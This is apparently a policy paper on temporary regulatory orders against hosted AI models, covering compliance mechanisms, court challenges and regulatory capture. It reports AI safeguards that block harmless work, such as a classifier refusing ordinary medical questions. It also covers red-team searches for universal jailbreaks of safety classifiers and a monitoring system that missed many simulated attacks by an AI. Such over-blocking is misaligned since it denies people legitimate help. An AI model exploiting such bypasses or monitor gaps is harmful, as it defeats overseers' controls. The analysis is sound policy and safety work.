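| Trigger | "Necessary and appropriate" | Urgent risk and an apparent breach of the act | Secret threshold of cyber capability | An incident that has already occurred | Broad, ongoing harm |
| Scope | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Any interim measure, including a ban | Testing before release | From suspended accounts to full shutdown | Suspension of public access |
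| Procedure | Request, with optional talks first | Immediate decision | Voluntary | Immediate order | Written finding, sent to Congress in 48 hours |
| Term | None set | None set | Up to 30 days of access | None set | 30 days |
| Renewal | None | None | None | None | Only with new evidence |
| Review | EU courts, at least for fines | EU courts | None | Secretary, then a federal court | An appeal process |

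The Commission's interim measures are the power now in force that most resembles a temporary product intervention. The Commission can use them quickly, before anyone is harmed, and can presumably choose something narrower than a full ban. However, they have no fixed term or renewal procedure, and their use depends on a breach.

The first two would be fairly easy to add. Because the interim power is in an implementing regulation, the Commission could amend it with the approval of a committee of member states, without a new law. It could copy the fixed, renewable period from the Digital Services Act, require new tests before each renewal, and show the developer the main evidence within a few days of the order. To remove the need for a breach, the European Parliament and the member states would probably have to change the AI Act.

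The United States has no comparable power in force, since the executive order is voluntary and the export controls used in June had no published standard and no end date. The Kill Switch Act and the Atlantic Council proposal would work better together, because the bill has the technical controls, graduated measures and court review, while the proposal has the written finding, the 30-day term and renewal on new evidence. Both would still need a trigger that lets the government act on a credible danger before it causes harm.

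## Which capabilities and channels could be restricted

An order works only if the developer can carry it out and the regulator can check the result. The developer of a hosted model has seven main ways to comply. The times below are rough estimates informed by the few cases so far.

| Means | Time to apply | How a regulator could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model to refuse | Weeks | Run hidden tests on the new version |
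| Classifiers on requests and answers | Hours to tighten, weeks to rewrite | Send banned and harmless requests from ordinary accounts |
| Removing tools or network access | Hours | Ask the agent to use them |
| Identity checks | Weeks, unless the developer already knows its users | Try to register with false details and audit a sample of accounts |
| Rate limits | Hours | Run a test account up to the limit |
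| Country blocks | A day or two | Connect from inside the country |
| Full shutdown | Hours | Send a request through every channel |

### Retraining and classifiers

A developer can train a model to refuse banned requests by rewarding it for turning down examples of them. This behavior is then part of the model's weights, so it applies in every hosted channel. However, the model may also refuse harmless requests that resemble the banned ones, and a user who words a banned request unusually may still get an answer. The developer also has to retest the whole model after the training.

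A classifier is separate from the model, so the developer can change it without changing the model. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) has two stages. A detector that uses very little compute monitors every exchange as the model writes, and a small language model trained for the purpose checks more carefully where needed. The system refused only 0.05% of real traffic. Testers found no single technique that made the model answer all eight of their target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

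Fable 5's classifiers intervened far more often, in just under 5% of sessions at launch, according to Anthropic. The two figures aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many requests, but much of the difference is probably due to the breadth of Fable 5's restrictions, which sent most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model.

Because harmful requests are rare, even a small error rate can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of them while wrongly blocking 0.05% of the rest. It blocks 99 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones. If it wrongly blocks 5%, it blocks about 50,000 harmless ones. An order should therefore limit both missed harmful requests and wrongly blocked harmless ones, because a developer told only to stop every banned request would block more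 harmless ones too.

Before release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks. One testing firm tried 30 publicly known techniques, and none worked on its single-message requests. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal bypass in a short test, and Amazon's researchers found a narrower bypass within two days of the release. A regulator should therefore treat a clean test result as evidence only about the kinds of attack tested.

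If a regulator tests a restriction by sending 300 banned requests and the classifier stops them all, the regulator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar requests get through. But even if only 1% get through, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the developer also needs to notice accounts that keep trying.

Making a classifier stricter is much faster than making it accurate. Anthropic can widen its "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice and retraining the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the retrained classifier cut biology-related interventions by about 85%. A regulator could similarly order a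 broad block on the first day and set a deadline for narrowing it.

### Restricting tools, users and places

The developer can remove tools such as a web browser from agents in its own products within hours, although ordinary users lose them too. It has less control over tools used through the API, because a customer's software can run whatever commands the model writes.

The developer could instead leave the tools in place and watch for misuse, which is less crude than removing a dangerous tool but also less dependable. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a Salesforce product that can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, but somebody has to notice the problem first. Anthropic ran its monitoring system ten times on 40 simulated attacks by an AI. The system missed the same 20 attacks in all ten runs and caught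 only eight attacks every time.

Identity checks let the developer treat users differently. They shut out people who lack the right documents or don't want to share them, and they don't catch stolen accounts or approved users who pass answers on. Checking only an email address would achieve little, since companies have used thousands of fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities by training on its answers, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

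Rate limits cap how much each account can use the model. Developers already measure usage for billing, so they can lower the cap quickly. A lower cap helps against harms that depend on volume, such as mass fraud, but does not prevent a single dangerous answer. It mainly inconveniences heavy users with legitimate work.

A country block rejects connections from internet addresses in one country. It affects every user there, but anyone can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from elsewhere. A VPN can't get around a full shutdown of a hosted model, but a shutdown cuts off all access for every user, as happened in June when Anthropic could not check its users' nationality.

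### Finding a flaw to fix it or to exploit it

A capability restriction depends on the developer being able to separate the banned task from the rest of the model's work, which is hard in cybersecurity. To find a flaw, the model reads a program, works out what its programmers failed to anticipate, and looks for an input that triggers the mistake. A defender uses that input to confirm the flaw and test the repair, while an attacker uses it to break in. Training the skill out of the model would therefore hinder defenders as well as attackers.

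Anthropic therefore divides requests by what they offer attackers and defenders:

| Category | Examples | Fable 5's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking into it | Block until the company can verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
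| Benign | Repairing known flaws, debugging | Allow, apart from errors |

Security professionals routinely do high-risk work, and whether it is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. A classifier can assess only the conversation, in which an attacker can falsely claim to have permission.

The boundary also moves as other tools improve. Anthropic tries to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover Log4Shell at that time would have been severe, but today it would not help an attacker, because every scanner detects the flaw. The principle is sensible but hard to enforce, since a classifier may have to block or allow a search before anyone knows how unusual the result will be. An order could more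 easily ban a later step, such as writing the exploit.

Since September 2026, Anthropic has let users of Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code but not develop exploits for them. The company reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of this drop comes from the looser rule, so the figure overstates how much more accurate the classifier has become.

Biology has the same difficulty. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom.

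### One danger, three possible orders

Suppose tests show a hosted model can write working exploits for unknown flaws in common server software. The regulator could draft a 30-day order in three ways.

| Written by | What the developer must do | Main cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Stop the model from writing or running exploits, but let it find and repair flaws in source code | Some ordinary programming requests fail | Users may bypass the block |
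| Channel | Close the API and agent products, but keep chat without tools | Businesses that have nothing to do with security lose their service | A person can copy code out of the chat and run it |
| User group | Supply only organizations whose identity and security work the developer has verified | Everyone else loses the whole model | An approved user may misuse it or lose control of an account |

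Restricting a capability does the least damage to other users. The order should set numerical standards, for example that the block must stop at least 99% of the regulator's hidden tests and interrupt no more than 1% of ordinary programming sessions. The developer may need several days to meet these standards, so the regulator could close the API and agent products until the block passes.

Verified defenders could be exempt from all of these restrictions. Anthropic already offers Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, to vetted security and life-science organizations, but at launch only some American organizations could use it. An exemption in an order should depend on the applicant's work and security, since a hospital's defenders in Madrid have the same need as those in Boston.

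### When countries blocked AI services

Italy was the first Western country to force a major chatbot offline. On 30 March 2023, the president of its data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order provisionally limiting OpenAI's use of the personal data of people in Italy. One concern was that children were receiving unsuitable answers, according to Garante Privacy (2024). Although the order restricted data processing rather than ChatGPT itself, OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy, the legal newsletter IRIS Merlin reported.

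The order had no fixed term, but under Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the regulator would suspend it once OpenAI completed a list of measures due by 30 April. ChatGPT returned two days before that deadline, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *ChatGpt è tornata di nuovo disponibile in Italia*. These public conditions gave OpenAI a clear way to get the order suspended, which Anthropic did not have in 2026.

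Two groups of economists used the block to study programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before and after the block began. They found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of work, though Italian users resolved slightly fewer reported problems. Less experienced users' chance of producing something on a given day rose by about 10% for two days, and project owners accepted a larger share of their changes. The evidence for the higher acceptance rate is stronger, because the rise in output is no longer clearly significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

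The first version of this study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported that output fell by about 50% for two days. It covered only about 8,000 users, and the 2024 paper replaces it, so the 50% figure is no longer good evidence.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block until four weeks after it. Italian programmers' productivity fell by 6.4% during the block, and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When ChatGPT returned, these programmers reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6% more. Beginners lost the most productivity, the opposite of the earlier study's result. The longer period makes *Beyond Code* a better guide to a month-long order, but the studies' conflicting results are a reason for caution. Both studies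 count activity on GitHub, which is a rough measure of useful work.

Some Italians tried to get around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that it raised the relative share of Google searches about VPNs by 52 percentage points on the first working day and by about 21 points over the week. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals users' locations, rose by roughly 9%. The economists had no daily data on VPN use, so they could not measure how many people kept using ChatGPT.

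Italy's action against the Chinese company DeepSeek was less successful. The Garante asked DeepSeek for information on 28 January 2025. The company answered the next day that it did not operate in Italy, that European data law did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from Italian app stores. On 30 January the Garante ordered a "definitive" limitation with immediate effect, although its investigation had only begun. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) notes that the website still worked for registered users.

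Months later, people could still use the website and any copy of the app they had already downloaded, according to Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*. The Garante had written to an association of internet providers but had no legal power to make them block the service.

Almost a year after another Italian authority told DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data, Italy's competition authority was negotiating with the company over warnings about false answers. AGCM (2025), the competition authority's decision of 16 December, records that on 10 December officials asked the chatbot how it was and received a friendly reply. The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) reported that by January 2026 DeepSeek's site was showing a longer warning in Italian.

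In January 2026 Malaysia and Indonesia became the first countries to block Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people were using it to make sexualized fake images (Ng and Tarigan, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, 2026). Malaysia suspended it on 11 January and restored it on 23 January. Two days earlier, officials had met representatives of X, the platform that offers Grok, to review its new safeguards (Digital Policy Alert, *Communications and Multimedia Commission lifted temporary restriction on access to Grok application*, 2026).

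Indonesia let Grok resume about a week after Malaysia did. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reports that X had introduced "layered" measures, which officials promised to keep checking. According to Marketing-Interactive, officials also threatened to reimpose the ban if they found violations.

OpenAI and X changed their services to regain access, but DeepSeek denied being in the Italian market. A law on AI models should therefore let the regulator extend an order to app stores, cloud companies and internet providers if a foreign developer refuses to comply.

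### How much time an order can buy

An order against one model limits access to a dangerous capability only until another model offers it without adequate safeguards. If a rival releases such a model L days after the first model's release, and the order takes effect d days after that first release, the order limits access for at most L − d days.

How long L is depends on the task. For the flaws in Amazon's report it was zero, because older models could already find them.

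OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, 17 days after Fable 5 came out. In Anthropic's later comparison of more general skills, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.2% on a coding benchmark, against 70.5% for Fable 5, and 22.4% on a science benchmark, against 24.7%. These tests do not measure skill at writing exploits, and Fable 5's safeguards may have lowered its scores. But the results suggest that a leading developer's advantage over its closest rival may last only weeks. Open-weight models usually take some months to catch up.

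| Time until a rival catches up | Order after 3 days | Order after 30 days | Order after 199 days, as with binary options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 days | 14 days | None | None |
| 90 days | 87 days | 60 days | None |
| 180 days | 177 days | 150 days | None |

The regulator can gain more time by extending the order to rival hosted models as they appear. It cannot do this with open-weight models, because anyone who has downloaded one can run it without the developer's classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The regulator could still order hosting platforms to remove the files and cloud companies to stop selling access. Because the largest models need expensive hardware, this would deter some people, but not a well-funded criminal group.

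A few weeks can still be valuable if defenders have access to the restricted model and use it to find and repair flaws before attackers get a similar one. If the order cuts defenders off too, that time is largely wasted. The regulator should also ask the developer to block attempts to copy the model through its answers, since copying helps rivals catch up sooner.

### Preparing for sudden loss

The Italian studies probably understate what software firms would lose today, because models now do much larger jobs. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 had updated a 50-million-line codebase in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months. If a restriction took effect halfway through such a project, the firm would have to stop or finish it with a weaker model.

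Even a narrow order could harm hospitals. When Fable 5 launched, its biology block also applied to everyday medical questions, such as how to interpret laboratory results. A hospital using the model for that work would still have had access to it but found it much less useful. Any block on hacking tasks creates a similar problem for cyber defenders. Excessive blocking can also drive customers away. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

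The most useful remedy is to fall back to an earlier model. Anthropic's apps do this automatically for blocked requests, but API customers must set it up themselves, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Until they do, their software only receives a notice that the model has stopped. A hospital's software might then fail even though a suitable replacement was available. A law could require developers to keep an earlier model running and have important customers test the switch in advance.

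Falling back to an earlier model helps only if that model lacks the banned ability. In Amazon's test, Opus 4.8, which answered Fable 5's blocked requests, could find the same flaws as Fable 5. Switching models would not have protected anyone from that technique, so the regulator should also test the replacement.

The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* objects that requiring a shutdown mechanism would create a weak point in banks, power grids and water systems that rely on AI agents. Customers of a hosted model already depend on its developer, which can cut them off, so the requirement would not create that dependence. But an attacker who gained control of the switch could do great damage. Developers could reduce the risk by requiring several people to approve a shutdown, and operators of essential services could keep a way to work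 without the model.

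## Would an order against an AI model survive in court?

A developer that can comply with an order may still prefer to challenge it in court. No American court has ruled on an order that took an AI model off the market, so the best guide is how judges have treated orders against financial products, drugs and companies. Judges ask whether the law authorized the order, whether the evidence supported it, whether the procedure was fair, and whether the order went too far. An American judge also needs a live dispute, which is a particular problem for short orders because they may expire before the judge rules.

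### Did the law grant the power?

The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on export law, which covers information ("technology") as well as machinery, and on its "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing technology to foreign nationals inside the United States as an export. The Commerce Department can tell a single company by letter, without public consultation, that a particular export now needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had often used these "is informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but describes the breadth of the June order as unprecedented.

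This theory works only if letting someone use a model remotely counts as exporting it. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have been controlling:

- **The weights.** They are the clearest example of technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees.
- **The answers.** Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which may include software for cyberattacks. This could justify blocking certain answers, but it is a weak basis for blocking a whole model.
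- **Access to the running model.** The order covered this, and it is the hardest of the three to fit into the existing rules.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the objection to controlling access under export rules. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a "release" of its technology, and that potential access to technology is not a release either. Fable 5's users receive answers but never see the weights or code. The department had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

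The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, as Anthropic has complained. However, the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the compiled form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If sharing object code is not a release despite that possibility, giving users access to a model probably isn't either. A court might still treat the two differently, because companies have copied models' abilities this way on a large scale.

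The letter's legal citations were also a poor match for its scope. One cited rule concerns military intelligence users in a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered nearly all foreigners. The letter also cited a law on interim controls for emerging technologies, which fits better. But the process that law describes for identifying those technologies involves other departments and public comment, and other departments had not reviewed this order.

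These are serious objections, but a challenger could still lose. The 2018 export law exempts export decisions from the ordinary statute for challenging federal agencies. A challenger would therefore have to show that the order violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the department's powers, and a judge might let a doubtful reading of "export" stand.

A power written for the purpose would avoid most of this argument. Courts in Europe and the United States have upheld such powers for similar reasons.

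In 2012 Britain asked the EU's highest court to strike down ESMA's emergency power over short selling, in which an investor sells borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Britain argued that lawmakers had given an agency too much discretion. The court upheld the power in January 2014, against the recommendation of its legal adviser. ESMA could act only against a threat to markets or financial stability that had cross-border effects, and only if national regulators had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consider side effects, consult other bodies and review each measure at least every three months. The court concluded that, under these conditions, ESMA's powers were precisely defined and judges could check them.

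In the American case, *Touby v. United States* (1991), a couple convicted of making a designer drug called Euphoria challenged the temporary order that had made it illegal. They argued that Congress had given the Attorney General its power to create crimes. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the imminent-hazard test and the law's other conditions, such as a duty to consider the health secretary's comments, limited the Attorney General's discretion.

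The Court also addressed the bar on judicial review of these orders, noting that a person charged with a crime can still challenge the order as a defense. That may be enough for a drug maker already on trial, but an AI developer would have to defy the order and risk punishment before a judge would hear its case. An AI law should therefore give the developer a direct right to sue.

Both courts accepted broad emergency powers because the legislature had specified what danger the official must find and what else to consider. The European Commission's interim power over AI models is less secure because the Commission created it in an implementing regulation, whereas EU lawmakers wrote ESMA's power into legislation.

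### Was the evidence good enough?

Judges usually let regulators act on uncertain evidence. In *Forsham v. Califano*, the 1977 case on phenformin, the highest estimate of the drug's death rate was 16 times the lowest. The judge asked only whether the health secretary had considered the relevant factors and reached a rational conclusion, and he refused to block the order. He also rejected the argument that an "imminent" hazard had to be a sudden crisis. Serious harm only had to be likely before the ordinary proceedings could finish.

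The European Commission was less successful with a group of appetite suppressants. It had let them stay on sale in 1996 with revised product information, but in March 2000 it ordered national governments to withdraw them. Several manufacturers sued, including the German company Artegodan, and an EU court annulled the orders in November 2002. The court accepted that a regulator may act on serious doubts without waiting for proof, but said new evidence must support those doubts. The Commission's experts had essentially the same data as in 1996, but had changed their view of how long a slimming drug must work to be worth taking.

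The court also ruled that the Commission had no power to order these withdrawals. The Commission appealed, and in 2003 the higher court upheld the result for that reason alone, without examining the ruling on evidence. The evidence ruling in *Artegodan* is therefore more a warning to regulators than a settled rule.

The two cases are fairly easy to reconcile. A regulator can act on a rough estimate, but its order is vulnerable in court if it reverses an earlier decision on the same facts. This matters for AI because officials may test a model before release, raise no objection, and later want to restrict it. In June the government had a new fact, because Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards after the release. Its case would have been much weaker if officials had only reread their own tests and become more worried.

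An American court normally judges an agency's order by the reasons and evidence the agency had when it acted. Before issuing an order, an AI regulator should therefore save the prompts it used, the exact version of the model and the answers it received. It should also test a few rival models, because the developer will probably argue first in court that those models can do the same thing.

### Was the procedure fair, and what was the motive?

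The fullest recent ruling on government action against an AI developer concerns a procurement blacklist. Early in 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced that he would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal label followed on 3 March. Ordinary customers could buy Claude throughout, so this was not a product ban, but much of the court's reasoning would apply to one.

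On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. In it, the government warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the government stopped defending that allegation.

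Lin found that this mistake made the lack of notice especially serious. Under the Constitution's due process guarantee, a court weighs the company's interest, the risk of error, how far additional notice would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government. Anthropic could easily have corrected the error if anyone had shown it the memorandum. The government could have skipped advance notice in a real emergency, but it had shown no urgency. Its remaining worry was that Anthropic might tamper with future models, but the department decides when to install those.

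She relied partly on a ruling nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had labeled a military company. Unless there is a specific need for urgency, the government must notify a company before labeling it this way, disclose the unclassified evidence and let the company answer in writing. An AI regulator could do this in a few hours by sending the developer the test results and asking for a reply. If that would be too slow, it could issue the order first and hear the developer within days.

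However, winning on procedure alone may not be enough to get an order against a model lifted. In Hesai's case, the appeals court sent the decision back to the Pentagon but left the label in place. Lin canceled Anthropic's label because she also found substantive errors.

On motive, Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without that criticism, and it failed, mainly because of its own statements. The memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk, and Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance". The day after the label became final, the official who had written the memorandum told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the company might sabotage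 military software.

A retaliation claim against the June export order would have been harder to win, because Amazon's findings gave officials a reason to act that was unrelated to Anthropic's opinions. Still, Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies, as Rozenshtein points out.

Anthropic fared worse in Washington. Hegseth had also relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and only the federal appeals court there, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under that law. In April the court refused to suspend the label while the case continued. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25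 September it ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

The disagreement comes partly from the wording of the two laws. The one Lin applied concerns what "an adversary" might do to a system, while the other concerns what "any person" might do. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean operating or controlling something skillfully, with or without a bad motive. The dissenting judge thought Congress was concerned with deliberate, deceptive sabotage. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects that a company could now count as a security risk for openly insisting on its contract terms.

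The judges also differed in how far they trusted the government on national security, and that difference would probably matter more in a case about a dangerous model. An AI regulator should not count on the deference the D.C. Circuit showed, because that court was considering what the military buys for itself during a conflict. A ban on sales to the public affects many more people, and the government could not defend it as a customer's choice about what to buy.

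Neither case is settled precedent. The government appealed Lin's earlier injunction in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the Washington case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

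### Did the measure go too far?

In the EU, a regulator's measure must be suitable for its purpose and no more burdensome than necessary. American law has no such general rule, but particular statutes often contain one. Before labeling Anthropic, Hegseth had to determine that "less intrusive measures" were not reasonably available, and had to tell Congress which ones he had considered. He repeated the statute's wording without discussing any alternative. Lin held that this was not enough, especially since the department could have removed Claude through its normal purchasing rules.

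The ban on contractors went even further, and would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts department. The government eventually conceded that no statute authorized the ban.

The export order might have faced similar difficulties under a law that required proportionality. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the order cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the models. Stopping an allied government's safety tests seems unlikely to have reduced the danger.

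Restricting a capability is easier to defend than suspending a whole model because the regulator can point to everything it left available. A regulator that wants a full suspension should record which narrower measure it considered and why it would fail. A short term also helps, although a court may become less patient if the regulator keeps renewing the order.

### Are a model's answers speech?

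A developer or its customers could argue that the First Amendment protects what a model writes. In 2000, in a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. Americans also have a right to receive information, including from abroad, so a person who asks a model about chemistry has an interest in the answer even if the model has no rights of its own.

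The law is unsettled on whether a chatbot's output is speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a case about a teenager's death, was not prepared to hold at that stage that Character.AI's output was speech. Judge Lin's ruling does not settle the question either. FIRE, EFF and others' *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supported Anthropic in that case, but Lin protected the company's own public criticism of the government, so she did not need to decide whether Claude's answers are speech.

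Congress has barred the president from using emergency sanctions to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. Legion, the legal technology company that sued over the export order, argued that Fable 5 and its answers belong in this category. But Harvard Law Review points out that export law has no identical limit, so the argument would be stronger against a sanctions order. Export law does exempt published software, which might have helped Anthropic, but it is doubtful that a model with secret weights counts as published.

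If a court treats a model's answers as speech, much will depend on why the government restricts them. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court accepted that preventing China from collecting Americans' data had nothing to do with what people said on the app, so the law had to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. A law aimed at particular ideas or subjects usually faces a much stricter test.

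An order that bars a model from "discussing cyberattacks" would cover journalism and teaching. A regulator would be safer barring the model from producing working exploit code for unknown flaws and from running attacks through an agent's tools. Running an attack is conduct, and the First Amendment does not protect a crime just because someone used words to plan it. Exploit code is a harder case because programmers also use it to share ideas, so an exemption for verified researchers would help the government defend the order as well as help the researchers.

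An order against open weights would face a stronger free speech objection than one against a hosted service. Putting weights online is publication, and American courts are very suspicious of orders that stop publication in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required any such restraint to be brief, with a prompt decision by a judge and the burden of proof on the censor. A fixed term would help meet these conditions, but the law would also need to require quick court review.

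### Is there still a dispute to decide?

Legion, an American company, sued on 23 June, 11 days after the export order, asking the court to cancel it and saying it would seek an injunction. Legion's Canadian developers, who work from Canada, could no longer use the models its product depended on. The government lifted the controls a week later and Legion dropped the case, so no judge decided whether an agency could shut off commercial AI without evidence or process. Legion's lawyer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the case "was never just about Legion" but about that question.

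Federal courts can decide only live disputes. Once an order has ended and a judgment would no longer change anything for the person who sued, the case is normally moot and the court must dismiss it. The Anthropic cases show how little time courts have to rule on a short order before it ends.

| Case | Filed | First decision on suspending the government's action | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legion, export order | 23 June 2026 | None before the controls ended on 30 June | None |
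| Anthropic, California | 9 March 2026 | Suspended after 17 days | After 171 days |
| Anthropic, D.C. Circuit | 9 March 2026 | Refused after 30 days | After 200 days |

A developer that sued on the first day of a 30-day order might get an early ruling before the order expired, but it would have little chance of a full judgment. Even ASIC's 18-month order against Cigno's lending model expired before the final appeal ruling. The draft AI Kill Switch Act allows 60 days to ask for court review, twice the length of a 30-day order.

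Mootness has two main exceptions. Under the first, a court can continue with a case if the government voluntarily stopped the challenged conduct but might start again. To end the case, the government has to make it "absolutely clear" that the conduct will not recur. Lin rejected the government's reliance on its own restraint because the government was still defending the blacklist and would not agree to an order against it.

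The second exception covers disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The challenged action must end before the courts could finish a case, and the same party must reasonably expect to face it again. The Supreme Court has treated two years as too short, so a 30-day order would easily meet the first condition. The second condition is harder to meet, though Anthropic could argue that it will release more powerful models and that officials may well react the same way. Legion would have had to predict that the government would again restrict a model it depended on, for reasons similar enough to raise the same legal question.

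Also, an exception helps only if someone sues. Anthropic did not challenge the export order in court and said it was "grateful to the administration" for its partnership in resolving the matter. A developer that needs the government's cooperation may prefer to negotiate, so the law should let seriously affected customers sue too.

Automatic review would be better still, because it would not depend on anyone choosing to sue. American judges can already issue emergency restraining orders without hearing the other side, but those orders generally expire within 14 days unless the judge extends them. An AI law could copy this by letting the regulator issue its order at once and requiring it to send the evidence to a designated court within two days. The developer and its customers could respond, and the order would lapse on day 14 unless a judge had found that the evidence met the trigger. The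 judge could see secret material in private and appoint a technical adviser. A judge ruling within two weeks would probably defer heavily to the regulator, but would at least have to make a written finding and would catch an error as basic as the one in the Pentagon's memorandum.

Two smaller changes would help developers challenge orders that end before a full judgment. The law could treat a renewal as part of the original order, so that the developer doesn't have to start a new case for each renewal. It could also let the developer claim a small fixed sum in damages. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that a claim for even one dollar can allow a case to continue after the unlawful conduct has stopped. Congress would have to consent to such claims, because people generally can't sue the federal government for money without its permission.

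In Europe a company can seek damages after an unlawful measure ends, and EU courts may still hear its challenge if the measure could be repeated. But the manufacturers in *Artegodan* waited 32 months for their first judgment, and Artegodan later lost its claim for compensation. A rival may match a frontier model within weeks, so its developer would gain very little from winning that late.

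## Who could bend the power to their own ends

An order that courts would uphold can still serve the wrong people. Developers want to block or soften orders against their own models, rivals may want regulators to issue them, and politicians can use them to reward supporters and punish critics.

### Developers that soften the rules

A ban costs one developer a great deal, while most of the people it protects gain only a little each, so the developer has the strongest reason to lobby. Its best opportunities come before any order, when lawmakers set the conditions for using the power and when the regulator decides whether the evidence meets them, and it gets another at each renewal.

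Industry pressure helped shape President Trump's executive order of June 2026. According to Developments Today's *Washington wants an earlier look at advanced AI*, a nearly final version with a 90-day review was paused after David Sacks argued that long waits would hold back American AI. Industry leaders had also opposed it. The signed version allowed 30 days for review. This is good evidence that industry influenced the order but weaker evidence of capture, since 30 days may be enough for useful tests. The consumer group Public Citizen called the result industry self-regulation.

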